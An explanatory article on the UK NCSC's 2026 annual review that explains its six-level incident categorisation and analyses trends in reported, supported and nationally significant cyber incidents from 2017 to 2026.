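# The NCSC Annual Review 2026 and the UK's record of serious cyber incidents

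## What is the NCSC, and how does an attack become a counted incident?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that works on cyber security for the whole country. It publishes advice, warns organisations of threats and helps the victims of serious attacks. The latest annual review of its work, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, appeared on 3 November 2026 and covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026, which the NCSC (2026) calls its tenth year.

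Press coverage of these reviews tends to lead with the number of "nationally significant" incidents. NCSC staff produce this count by sorting cases, and readers who do not know the sorting rules can easily mistake it for something else, such as the number of attacks on Britain.

### The centre and the limits of its job

The government created the NCSC in 2016 under a five-year National Cyber Security Strategy, according to the NCSC's review of its second year (2018). In a leaflet for victims from the same year, the NCSC said it was created because cyber threats to the UK were growing in frequency and sophistication. Its founding mission, which chief executive Richard Horne restated in the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), is to make the UK "the safest place to live and work online".

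The centre's help is free to victims, and much of it is information. Because the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, it can sometimes tell a victim who the attacker is, what the attacker probably wants, whether there are other victims and whether the intrusion is likely to spread. It also manages the victim's dealings with government departments and advises on what to tell the public. Others do most of the hands-on repair. The NCSC's *Incident management*, a web page for victims, describes the centre as cooperating with the victim's own incident response provider and offers to introduce victims to commercial firms that the centre has certified. The 2018 leaflet said the NCSC might send responders "in some circumstances". But the Local Government Association's *Reporting to the NCSC*, which is guidance for councils, says that NCSC technical staff are highly unlikely to visit to fix systems,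 and that those who do come are usually there for liaison or specialist intelligence work.

The NCSC is neither a criminal investigator nor a regulator. The National Crime Agency (NCA), regional organised crime units (police teams that each serve several forces) and local police run criminal investigations. If a breach of personal data is likely to put people's rights at risk, the victim must tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, even if the victim has already told the NCSC.

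The NCSC promises not to pass a victim's details to regulators without the victim's consent, though it may give them totals and anonymised details, and it may share cases with the police where it thinks that appropriate. The promise probably brings in reports from companies that would otherwise keep quiet for fear of the ICO finding out. Victims also have a small incentive to report, since the ICO may, according to the NCSC, take early engagement into account when it decides how to respond. The NCSC adds that the ICO has considered stating how much such engagement can reduce a fine. No one can obtain the NCSC's case records through Freedom of Information requests, which protects victims but also leaves outsiders without a list of cases against which to check the annual totals.

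### What kind of document the annual review is

The review is the NCSC's account of its own year, introduced partly by people it answers to. The NCSC called its 2018 review "a snapshot of our work", and it mixed data with interviews and testimonials. The 2026 edition opens with forewords by Horne and a minister and a message from the director of GCHQ. Its incident figures cover what reached the centre's incident management team, so they can miss attacks that nobody notices or that victims deal with privately. A rise in the count can come from more attacks, more reporting or both.

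Government policy mostly appears outside the review. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, a comment for the defence think tank RUSI, Jarnecki (2025) wrote that the review "is not a vehicle for announcing government policy" and should not be one. Ministers do mention their plans in the forewords, but the UK Government (2026) promised a separate National Cyber Action Plan with the detail of its 2026 measures.

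### From report to category

Most cases that victims report to the NCSC begin with an online form. According to the Local Government Association, the NCSC monitors the form around the clock and a duty officer replies. The association tells councils to report anything suspicious at once, before confirming an attack, so some reports will presumably turn out not to involve one. The NCSC (2023) also welcomes "for information" reports on any incident from organisations that may not want help but whose experience could be useful to others.

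Other cases begin with the NCSC, which often learns of an intrusion from its intelligence sources and partnerships before the victim does. It then tries to reach the victim by phone, email or automated alert, or very occasionally through the police. Because an unexpected call from an intelligence agency can easily be mistaken for a scam, the NCSC also runs a service for checking whether the contact is genuine.

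The automated alerts come from Early Warning, a free service for organisations that sign up to it. The NCSC combines its own information with feeds from public, commercial and closed sources, some of which are available to nobody else, and notifies subscribers of potentially suspicious activity on their networks. The subscriber then has to investigate. An alert may come early enough to stop an attack, or the activity may turn out to be harmless. The service covers only subscribers, which is one reason the government's planned Cyber Resilience Pledge asks major organisations to sign up to Early Warning.

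The incident management team triages each report by assessing how severe the incident is and how it could affect the UK, and may ask the victim questions. The team then assigns the incident a category, which determines the response. If the incident is classed as "significant", the NCSC appoints a named lead, who works directly with the victim and arranges meetings as often as the severity warrants. For less serious incidents, the police take charge and the victim may just receive advice.

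The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) gives the year's totals in the same order: reports received, cases that needed the team's support, and cases that the NCSC rated nationally significant. Early Warning alerts have a separate total. "Support" ranges from written advice to weeks of meetings, so the middle figure doesn't show how many organisations the team rescued.

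### The six categories

The NCSC and law enforcement announced the current scale in April 2018 at the NCSC's CYBERUK conference in Manchester (Computer Weekly, 2018). It replaced an earlier three-category scheme. The same scale now applies to every sector, from government departments and power companies to charities, schools and private individuals. *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (NCSC, 2023) defines each level and names who typically responds. The table summarises those definitions and adds an invented example of each level.

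| Category | Definition (condensed) | Who leads the response | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services, or an effect on national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers and the Cabinet Office, through the crisis committee COBR; the NCSC coordinates the technical side | Hospitals across a region lose their systems for weeks and patients die |
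| 2. Highly significant incident | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | NCSC, working closely with law enforcement and going to COBR if necessary | Several large banks cannot process payments for two days |
| 3. Significant incident | Serious impact on a large organisation or on wider or local government; or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC, usually with the NCA | A large university loses its teaching and records systems for a month |
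| 4. Substantial incident | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation; or considerable risk to a large one or to wider or local government | NCSC or law enforcement, depending on the case | A medium-sized haulage company cannot dispatch its lorries for a week |
| 5. Moderate incident | Attack on a small organisation; considerable risk to a medium-sized one; or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Law enforcement, probably a regional unit or local force | A dental surgery loses its appointment book |
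| 6. Localised incident | Attack on an individual; or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police, with NCA input as required | A thief takes over one person's email account |

"Nationally significant" incidents are those in categories 1 to 3. The term is easy to confuse with "significant", the label for category 3 alone. "Highly significant" means category 2 alone, and category 4, "substantial", falls outside the group. The grouping dates from the launch of the scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC: New Categorization Framework Will Improve Cyber-Response* reported that the centre wanted to hear immediately about any attack with a possible national impact, meaning categories 1 to 3. Victims of lesser attacks were to go to Action Fraud, which was then the national reporting line for fraud and cybercrime.

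The definitions rank a considerable risk one category below a serious impact on the same kind of victim. For central government, a serious impact is category 2 and a considerable risk is category 3. The equivalent categories are 3 and 4 for a large organisation, and 4 and 5 for a medium-sized one. Early signs of activity rank one category lower again, at 5 for a large organisation and 6 for a medium-sized one. An intrusion can therefore be nationally significant before it does any damage, if it threatens something important enough.

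The NCSC's definitions do not attach figures to the words "serious", "considerable" or "large", such as a number of customers cut off or a sum of money lost. Categorising an incident therefore requires judgement, and only the NCSC's incident team and its counterparts in law enforcement have the authority to do it. The Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* names the six categories for Scottish public bodies but leaves out the fuller descriptions, on the ground that assessment is not a matter for the individual organisation. The judgement matters most between categories 3 and 4, where it determines whether a case enters the headline count.

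The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body whose technical committee is led by former NCSC head Ciaran Martin, ranks incidents from 1 for the mildest to 5 for the worst, using factors such as the affected population and the financial impact (IT Brew, 2025). The NCSC numbers its categories in the opposite order, so its category 1 is a national emergency.

### Three invented incidents

Suppose the maker of a remote-access device publishes a patch for a flaw in it, but a joinery firm, a council and the operator of a regional power network don't install the patch. A criminal gang then uses the flaw to break into all three.

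The gang encrypts the nine-person joinery firm's order book, drawings, payroll and backups, and two months later the firm closes. The attack still belongs in category 5, because the firm is small and the attack has no wider effect. A regional crime unit or the local police force would probably lead the response, and the owner would receive advice. The category would be the same if a foreign intelligence service had carried out the attack using a previously unknown flaw, because none of the six definitions mentions the attacker's skill, motive or nationality.

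The incident's category rises as the attack on the council, a large one in England, progresses. On Monday a technician notices odd logins and reports them to the NCSC without waiting for proof. Early signs of activity against government point to category 5. By Wednesday investigators have found that the gang holds administrator passwords, which is a considerable risk to local government, so the case now fits category 4. Published guidance differs slightly on who leads the response to a category 4 incident. The NCSC says either it or law enforcement can lead, while the Local Government Association tells councils that the NCSC will typically pass the details to the NCA, which then tasks a regional unit or local force. On Friday night the gang encrypts the systems behind housing benefit and social care. That is a serious impact on local government, which makes the incident category 3 and therefore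 nationally significant.

Meanwhile, the council reports the crime to Report Fraud, the national service for victims, and, if residents' data is at risk, reports the breach to the ICO. The housing and local government ministry separately judges whether the attack is severe enough to trigger a government-funded response team. If it is, a contractor typically calls within 30 minutes to help contain the attack and remove the intruders, but the council pays for rebuilding its systems afterwards. The Local Government Association warns councils that an incident's category may change as the facts come in. The NCSC's definitions do not specify which category goes into the annual count if it changes.

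At the power network operator, the gang crosses from the office computers into the network that controls substations. An engineer spots it and cuts the connection, so no customer loses power and the operator only has to pay some overtime. The incident is still category 3, because an intruder within reach of the switches poses a considerable risk to an essential service. If the gang had cut off a city's power for an evening, the incident would probably be category 2. Category 1 would need something like a winter blackout lasting days, with deaths or severe economic harm.

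The headline count therefore excludes the attack that destroyed a business but includes the one that broke nothing. The attack on the joinery firm ranks low because so little of the country depends on the firm. If the same nine people wrote the software that forty hospitals use to schedule operations, the same ransomware would stop surgery across the country. The victim would still be a small firm, but the case would belong in category 2 because of the serious impact on an essential service.

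## What did the NCSC record between September 2025 and August 2026?

The NCSC's incident management team received 1,831 reports in the 2026 review year. It supported the victims in 337 cases and rated 80 of those nationally significant. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026, Cyber Insurance News) and *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web) give the same three totals.

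| What the NCSC counted | Number | Share of the row above | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,831 | – | 5 a day |
| Supported incidents | 337 | 18% | 6 or 7 a week |
| Nationally significant incidents | 80 | 24% | 3 a fortnight |

More than four in five reports (1,494) did not lead to support. Presumably some went to the police, some came from organisations that wanted no help, and some were false alarms. Of the cases the team did support, 257, or about three quarters, fell below the threshold for national significance and are not counted in the headline figure.

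About one in 23 reports turned out to be a nationally significant incident. That proportion would fall if more councils followed the advice to contact the NCSC as soon as they notice an unusual login, even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

Over the same twelve months, the Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises, more than four times the number of reports. An organisation that received an alert, found an intruder and reported it to the NCSC could be counted in both totals, so adding them together would not give the number of victims.

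Neither Hinton nor Constantin divides the 80 by category or gives a number for ransomware. For the previous year, Infosecurity Magazine reported 18 highly significant incidents (category 2) and no national emergency (category 1). Without the same breakdown for 2026, we can't tell whether the 80 were almost all category 3 or included a good number of more serious incidents. A category 1 incident seems very unlikely, because journalists covering the review would almost certainly have led with it. The missing ransomware figure is harder to make up for, because that figure would have given some idea of how many of the 80 were the work of criminals seeking money.

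### The four ways in

At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts, or exploiting external remote services. These categories match the names of techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, so the NCSC's analysts probably used it to sort the cases.

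A public-facing application is a program that anyone can reach over the internet, such as a customer website, a mail server or a system for transferring large files. Attackers scan the internet for copies of the program that have a particular flaw, then send them a specially built request. If it works, the program releases data or runs the attacker's commands, without any employee having to click on anything.

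Phishing depends on an employee's mistake. The attacker sends a message that seems to come from a bank, a colleague or the IT department, and the recipient opens a malicious file or types a password into a copy of a familiar login page.

An attacker who misuses a valid account signs in with a real username and password. The password may come from phishing, a breach at another company where the employee used the same password, or a criminal who sells stolen logins. The intrusion can be hard to spot because the attacker at first looks like a member of staff signing in.

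External remote services let an organisation's own people reach its systems from outside. They include virtual private networks, which connect a laptop at home to the office network, and remote desktop tools, which let someone operate an office computer from elsewhere. Attackers often need only a stolen password to get in, so this category overlaps with the misuse of valid accounts. It also overlaps with the exploitation of public-facing applications. For example, the invented gang that broke into a joinery firm, a council and a power network used a flaw in a remote-access device, which an analyst could reasonably file under either heading.

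Hinton matches the routes to defences that cyber insurers already ask their customers about. Prompt patching protects internet-facing systems. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, helps against phishing and stolen passwords. Codes protect less than some other kinds of proof, because a fake login page can collect the code along with the password and pass both on within seconds. The NCSC now recommends passkeys in place of passwords. A passkey is a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine website, so the user has nothing to type into a fake one.

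The 88% figure applies only to large organisations. Neither article gives the number of incidents behind it, so it can't be multiplied by 337 to get a count of cases. Constantin similarly attributes most successful attacks to known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials and social engineering (tricking people).

The four routes also cover most of the ways into a network from the internet. The alternatives, such as tampering with a supplier's software or planting an infected USB stick, usually take more work, so a high share is not very surprising. Hinton treats it as a sign of how little has changed, but he gives no equivalent figure for an earlier year. The 88% is more useful for deciding what a large organisation should protect first than for judging whether attackers have changed their habits.

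### Capable attackers and known flaws

The NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026), part of the review, draws lessons from the 337 supported incidents. Hinton quotes the seventh: "Sophisticated actors don't have to be sophisticated to gain access." He reports that the NCSC found the same in recent state-backed incidents, where attackers mostly exploited known vulnerabilities.

A known vulnerability is one that the software's maker or an outside researcher has already disclosed, usually along with a patch. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of the program with the old one, work out what the maker repaired, and attack organisations that have not yet installed the update. There are always many of these, because a factory may have to stop production to update its machines, a product may be so old that its maker no longer issues patches, or the IT department may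 have forgotten that a device exists.

An intelligence service that can find secret flaws still has good reasons to use public ones. A secret flaw loses much of its value once a defender catches someone using it, so it makes sense to save it for targets that can't be breached any other way. Public flaws are easy to find, and because criminals use them too, they reveal less about who the attacker is.

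However, the NCSC can describe only the intrusions that somebody detected. Defenders know what to look for when an attacker uses a published flaw, but an intrusion through a secret one may go unnoticed for years. Published flaws therefore probably account for a larger share of the state-backed incidents the NCSC recorded than of all state-backed intrusions.

The NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) opens by claiming only that basic security is still the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks" of today, meaning attacks with cheap, widely available tools. The seventh lesson extends the argument to states, since a patch that keeps out a criminal also keeps out a spy relying on the same flaw. But the criminal may move on to an easier victim, while a spy who wants something from one particular ministry is more likely to come back and try another way.

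Horne has repeatedly argued for the fundamentals. In June 2026 he complained of "far too many significant incidents" that were possible because organisations lacked them. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that at the review's launch in November he spoke of vulnerabilities that people had tolerated "for far too long". Keeping up with patches is a large job, though. Horne said that major technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

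### Which states, and how many incidents?

The NCSC considers the most serious adversaries to be the same as ten years ago. According to Constantin's account of the review, the NCSC describes China's activity as the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge facing the UK, and Russia as the most audacious threat. It cites Iran-linked groups as an example of how cyber operations can cause indiscriminate, large-scale disruption.

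The NCSC is describing different qualities in China, Russia and Iran, not ranking them in that order. "Sustained" suggests patient work inside other people's networks, and "audacious" suggests willingness to take risks that other states avoid. A country could lead on only one of these. Constantin gives no number of incidents for any of the three, so the descriptions rest on the NCSC's judgement, which presumably draws on intelligence it cannot publish.

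Horne gave a figure for states as a group in RUSI's Annual Security Lecture in June 2026. He said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure "and its supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC believed about 75% of them had links to state actors. That is roughly 150 or more incidents, or about three a week.

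The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) differs from RUSI's account, which puts the 200 incidents in the year to May. Five months would mean 40 incidents a month instead of about 17. The headline also attributes all 200 to hostile states, whereas Horne linked those states to about three quarters. The "five months" may come from misreading "the year to May" as January to May. RUSI hosted the lecture, so its version is probably the right one.

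Horne's 200 and the 337 supported incidents cover different periods, so the difference of 137 is not a count of incidents unrelated to infrastructure. If Horne's year ran from June 2025 to May 2026, it shares only nine months with the review year. It would include June to August 2025, which belongs to the previous review, and leave out June to August 2026.

The definitions don't match either. The NCSC based the 337 on which victims needed its support and the 80 on how severe each case was. Horne's 200 depends on who the victim was, and the "supporting ecosystem" presumably includes suppliers and contractors. Early signs of an intruder at a medium-sized contractor could count towards the 200 and still rank in category 6, the lowest. A crippling attack on a large university would count towards the 80 but would not be an infrastructure incident. It is also unclear whether an incident the NCSC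 "managed" is the same as one it supported.

For similar reasons, the 75% does not apply to the year's other totals. The state-linked share of all 337 supported incidents is probably lower, because infrastructure is an obvious target for a foreign state that wants to spy on a rival or prepare to disrupt it, while criminals will attack almost anyone who might pay.

### The £14.7 billion estimate

The review also gives an estimate that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. Hinton and Constantin both trace this figure, which is not a total of losses in the NCSC's own cases, to government research that the NCSC cites. Neither names the study or explains its method, so their accounts don't show whether the researchers counted only direct costs, such as repairs and lost sales, or also the harm to customers and suppliers. They also don't show how the researchers allowed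 for attacks that victims never disclose. Estimates of this kind usually scale up from a sample of victims to the whole economy, so a few very expensive attacks in the sample can change the result considerably.

If the £14.7 billion estimate is even roughly right, most of that cost probably came from attacks that the NCSC rated below nationally significant or never heard about. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from its 2025 attack, and it would take 75 attacks that expensive to reach £14.7 billion. The NCSC rated 80 incidents nationally significant, but few of them can have cost nearly that much.

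## How do the figures compare with the centre's earlier annual reviews?

The NCSC counted 61% fewer nationally significant incidents in 2026 than in 2025. The 2026 count of 80 was only nine below the 2024 count of 89, and it was still higher than the 62 counted in both 2022 and 2023. Most of the fall in 2026 is therefore due to the unusually high count in 2025.

Comparisons with the years before 2022 are much harder, because the NCSC used to present its cases differently.

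### The ten review years

| Review year | Period covered | Early headline total | Reports | Supported incidents | Nationally significant | Highly significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First year of operation, from October 2016 | 590 | | | | |
| 2018 | Sept 2017 – Aug 2018 | 557 | | | | |
| 2019 | Sept 2018 – Aug 2019 | 658 | | | | |
| 2020 | Sept 2019 – Aug 2020 | 723 | | | | |
| 2021 | Sept 2020 – Aug 2021 | 777 | | | | |
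| 2022 | Sept 2021 – Aug 2022 | | 1,226 | 355 | 62 | 1 |
| 2023 | Sept 2022 – Aug 2023 | | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 4 |
| 2024 | Sept 2023 – Aug 2024 | | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 12 |
| 2025 | Sept 2024 – Aug 2025 | | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 18 |
| 2026 | Sept 2025 – Aug 2026 | | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | |

The headline totals and periods for 2017 to 2021 are the commonly quoted ones and have not been checked against the original reviews. Where a cell is blank, the figure is missing from this table, but the NCSC may well have published it.

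Most of the figures for 2022 to 2024 come from a chart in the NCSC's 2024 review. The figures for reports, supported incidents and nationally significant incidents come from Infosecurity Magazine for 2025 and The Next Web for 2026. The counts of highly significant incidents come from the IT company Advania, which reported that they grew "from 1 to 4 to 12 to 18" over four years. That series is consistent with the 2024 review, in which the NCSC described that year's 12 as a three-fold increase.

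### Where the series breaks

The headline total in the early reviews rose steadily to 777 in 2021, then fell to 355 supported incidents a year later. This is probably because the earlier totals included a wider range of cases than the NCSC now counts as supported incidents, not because serious cyber attacks halved in a year. No year was counted both ways, so one series can't be converted into the other.

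The 590 "significant" incidents reported in 2017 were also measured on a different scale from the 80 "nationally significant" ones. The NCSC classified the 2017 incidents under its old three-category scheme, which stayed in use until more than halfway through the 2018 review year. The two figures therefore don't show that serious attacks have fallen by 86% since the centre opened.

For the same reason, press descriptions of the 204 incidents in 2025 as a record need qualifying. Insurance Times called the figure a record and Infosecurity Magazine called it the highest number ever. It is the highest of the comparable figures, but those start in 2022 and covered only four years at the time.

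There is another break in 2023, which affects only the reports. The number of reports rose 64%, from 1,226 to 2,005. A footnote in the NCSC's 2024 review attributes the increase to a change in data collection and warns against comparing the new figure directly with earlier years. The NCSC received 779 more reports than in 2022 but supported only 16 more incidents, so most of the additional reports presumably concerned minor matters or ones that the old method would have left out. The fall in the proportion of reports that led to support, from 29% to 19%, therefore doesn't mean that the team had become less willing to help.

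The wording has also varied since 2022, with less effect. The 2024 chart uses "tips" for "reports" in the text beside it, and "incidents handled" for incidents "requiring support". It labels the most serious cases "highly significant and significant", meaning categories 2 and 3, whereas "nationally significant" also covers category 1, a national emergency. The two groups are identical in any year without a category 1 incident.

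The figures for supported and nationally significant incidents go back to 2022, but those for reports go back only to 2023. The figures for highly significant incidents cover 2022 to 2025. Each review year runs from September to August, although journalists sometimes blur the dates. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, for example, describes the same review year as both "the year to September" and the 12 months to August 2025.

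Even within these limits, the figures depend on how NCSC staff judge severity. If staff applied the definitions slightly more strictly or loosely, many cases could move into or out of the count without any change in the published wording.

### The odd year is 2025

| Review year | Change in reports | Change in supported incidents | Change in nationally significant incidents | Nationally significant share of supported incidents | Supported incidents below that level |
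|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | | 17% | 293 |
| 2023 | Not comparable | +5% | 0% | 17% | 309 |
| 2024 | −2% | +16% | +44% | 21% | 341 |
| 2025 | −12% | 0% | +129% | 48% | 225 |
| 2026 | +6% | −21% | −61% | 24% | 257 |

In 2026 the NCSC received slightly more reports than in 2025 (104 more), but it supported 92 fewer incidents and rated 124 fewer as nationally significant. The share of reports that led to support fell from a quarter in 2025 to 18% in 2026, close to the 19% of 2023.

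2025 stands out most clearly in the share of supported incidents that were nationally significant. The share was 48% that year, compared with between 17% and 24% in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026. If it had stayed at its 2024 level in 2025, the NCSC would have counted 89 nationally significant incidents again, and the fall to 80 in 2026 would have attracted little attention.

Chance alone can't account for the jump from 89 to 204 incidents. If incidents arrived independently and at a steady rate, the difference between two years' counts would typically be about the square root of their sum, which here is about 17. The actual difference was 115, about seven times as large. The fall to 80 in 2026 was also about seven times what chance would typically produce.

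Real incidents are not fully independent, because one flaw in a popular product can let attackers into many organisations within days. The NCSC's 2024 review attributes six of that year's 89 nationally significant incidents to two zero-day flaws (ones exploited before a patch existed) in Cisco's IOS XE software for network equipment and Palo Alto Networks' PAN-OS firewall software. Such clusters make the yearly count vary more than the simple calculation implies, but it would take a great many of them to add 115 incidents.

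CPO Magazine noted at the time that the overall numbers for 2025 were similar to those for 2024 and that the main difference was the share of nationally significant incidents. The number of incidents in which the centre's team gave support fell from 430 to 429. The team rated 115 more of them as nationally significant than in the previous year, and the number of lesser incidents fell by 116.

Category 3, the lowest of the nationally significant levels, accounted for 109 of the 115 additional incidents. Subtracting the highly significant incidents leaves 77 category 3 incidents in 2024 and 186 in 2025.

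At least two explanations fit these numbers. Attackers may have hit larger and more important organisations in 2025, leaving the incident team with less time for smaller victims, whom it could pass to the police. Or the team may have put into category 3 some cases it would have put into category 4 a year earlier. For the first explanation to hold, the drop in lesser cases would have to match the rise in serious ones almost exactly, which might well happen if the team has a fixed number of staff and can take on only so many cases a year. The yearly totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be partly right.

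The earlier shift from lesser to nationally significant incidents partly reversed in 2026. Nationally significant incidents fell by 124 while lesser ones rose by 32, or 14%, so the total number of incidents the NCSC supported fell by 92.

The 2026 figures look fairly ordinary compared with those for 2024. Reports were 6% lower, nationally significant incidents 10% lower and supported incidents 22% lower. The NCSC supported 337 incidents in 2026, the fewest in the five comparable years (2022 to 2026), but a slightly higher share of them was nationally significant than in any of the other years except 2025.

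The NCSC's public warnings have not risen and fallen with the incident count. In its 2024 review, the NCSC wrote that organisations in all sectors widely underestimated the risk. In 2025, when the count had more than doubled, Horne spoke of exposure growing "at an alarming pace". In November 2026, after the count had fallen by three fifths, he warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, as Martin reported. Horne based this warning on newly discovered vulnerabilities rather than on the incident count, so it could be right despite the fall.

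### Which figure rose by 50% in 2025?

In the 2025 figures, highly significant incidents (category 2) rose by 50%, from 12 to 18, which is the rise reported in headlines. Nationally significant incidents (categories 1 to 3) rose by 129%, from 89 to 204, which Infosecurity Magazine rounds to 130%.

Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) applies the 50% increase to the wrong group, nationally significant incidents. It then describes these as attacks that cause sustained disruption to essential services, affect national security or have severe economic and social consequences. That description is close to the NCSC's definition of a category 1 incident, a national emergency, and the NCSC recorded none of those in 2025. A reader could easily conclude that Britain had suffered about 200 national emergencies in a year.

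The two percentages are swapped. A 50% rise from 89 would give about 134 nationally significant incidents, not 204, and a 129% rise from 12 would give about 27 highly significant ones, not 18.

Security on Screen gives both figures correctly, and Jarnecki gives the 50% figure correctly. Insurance Times defines nationally significant incidents in words that match category 3. This definition accurately describes the minimum for an incident to be counted, and it also fits most of the group, since 186 of the 204 incidents were in category 3.

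Horne slightly overstated the share of incidents that were nationally significant in 2025. The European's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* quotes him as saying that they made up "over half the incidents handled", but the share was 48% (204 of 429), as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. The difference hardly matters for 2025, but "over half" would be badly wrong for any other year since 2022.

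Jarnecki took the 50% rise to suggest that the threat was growing faster than defences were improving. But the rise from 12 incidents in 2024 to 18 in 2025 is weak evidence by itself, because by the same square-root rule, two annual counts of about that size would typically differ by five or six through chance alone. The longer run is stronger evidence for his view, since the count rose every year and an increase from 1 to 18 in three years is very hard to put down to chance.

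Percentage growth also slowed, from 300% to 200% to 50%, but the first two percentages mean little because they are calculated from counts of 1 and 4. The absolute increases were 3, 8 and 6.

It is not clear whether the run continued in 2026, and the earlier shares vary too much to support a good estimate. Highly significant incidents made up 2% of nationally significant ones in 2022, 6% in 2023, 13% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. Applying those shares to the 80 incidents in 2026 gives between 1 and 11. The true number could also lie outside that range, since the number of highly significant incidents need not rise or fall with the number of less serious ones.

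### How much of the count is ransomware?

The NCSC's 2024 review shows that the count of nationally significant incidents was not a count of ransomware attacks, at least in that year. Readers might assume otherwise because most of the best-known attacks of recent years involved ransomware.

| 2024 review year | All cases | Ransomware | Ransomware share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,957 | 317 | 16% |
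| Supported incidents | 430 | 20 | 5% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 89 | 13 | 15% |

The NCSC received 317 reports of ransomware activity from victims and partners, up from 297 the year before. The sectors that reported the most were academia, manufacturing, IT, legal services, charities and construction. 6% of these reports led to support from the incident team, compared with 22% of reports overall. Of the 20 ransomware cases the team took on, it rated 13 nationally significant.

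This is probably because the police lead on ransomware attacks against small firms. The 13 included attacks that affected NHS trusts and the October 2023 attack on the British Library, which compromised most of its online systems.

That leaves 76 nationally significant incidents in 2024 that were not ransomware, including the six from the Cisco and Palo Alto flaws, assuming none of those ended in ransomware. The review does not break down the others by type. Many were probably espionage, which intruders try to hide and the public rarely hears about. According to Security on Screen, a substantial proportion of all the incidents the NCSC handled in 2025 had links to advanced persistent threat actors, which are skilled groups, often working for states, that try to stay inside a network for a long time.

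If ransomware accounted for about the same share of incidents in 2026 as in 2024, it was involved in only around a dozen of the 80. That share may have changed a good deal in two years, so this is a rough estimate at best.

According to the 2024 review, the NCSC also learned of 347 reports of data theft and extortion that year, up from 327 in 2023 and 276 in 2022. These overlap with the ransomware reports, because gangs now often copy a victim's files before encrypting them, so adding the two together would count some attacks twice. The rise from 276 to 327 also coincides with the change in data collection, so only the increase from 327 to 347 can be taken at face value.

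The NCSC's warnings to potential victims are even harder to compare across years. In 2024 the incident team sent organisations 542 individual notifications about incidents affecting them, more than double the 258 sent the year before. Almost half concerned signs that an attacker was preparing to use ransomware, so the rise in warnings may have kept some attacks out of the most serious categories.

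The automated Early Warning service sent about 12,000 alerts about vulnerable services in 2024, and in 2026 it alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises. These figures are not directly comparable, because one organisation can receive several alerts. They also cover different problems. A vulnerable service has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whereas a suspected compromise means that an attacker may already have gained access.

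### A decade of continuity and change

*Understanding the threat* (NCSC, 2026), part of the 2026 review, includes a chapter on the centre's first ten years and sums up the decade as a story of "both remarkable continuity and change".

WannaCry, the most famous attack of the NCSC's first year, shows the continuity. In May 2017 this ransomware spread by itself between Windows computers across much of the world, and English hospitals had to cancel appointments and turn patients away. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The NCSC wrote in its 2024 review that the vast majority of attacks still relied on well-known techniques and commonly understood weaknesses. In 2026 it made much the same point about state-backed attackers.

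The biggest changes have been in how attackers make money and whom they go through to reach their victims. WannaCry spread indiscriminately and demanded a few hundred dollars for each computer. In June 2024 criminals disrupted thousands of procedures and appointments across six NHS trusts by attacking a single supplier, Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories for the NHS. By then some gangs had stopped encrypting files and instead threatened to publish what they had stolen. Backups are less useful against this threat because restoring the files doesn't get the stolen copies back.

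The range of attackers has widened as well. In 2024 the NCSC described a growing commercial market in intrusion tools, which gives relatively unskilled buyers capabilities that would otherwise take decades to develop. It also reported that politically motivated hackers who sympathised with Russia or Iran had moved from knocking websites offline to trying to break into infrastructure. In February of that year the NCSC and its allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had got into American energy, transport and water networks, possibly to prepare for later sabotage.

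The NCSC expects AI to continue this pattern. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

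## Why did nationally significant incidents fall from 204 to 80?

The NCSC does not appear to have explained the fall publicly. Martin's account of the launch speech leaves it out and focuses on the rise in incidents that Horne expects. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), its press release for the review, leads with AI-powered attacks and the consequences of "tech on the cheap". Every explanation is a hypothesis for now, though the review may contain a reason that journalists did not report.

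The NCSC has not credited its own work for the fall, which is weak evidence that it does not believe its work was the cause. Horne made the rise in serious incidents central to his message in 2025, so if the NCSC believed its work had since cut them by three fifths, it would have had every reason to say so.

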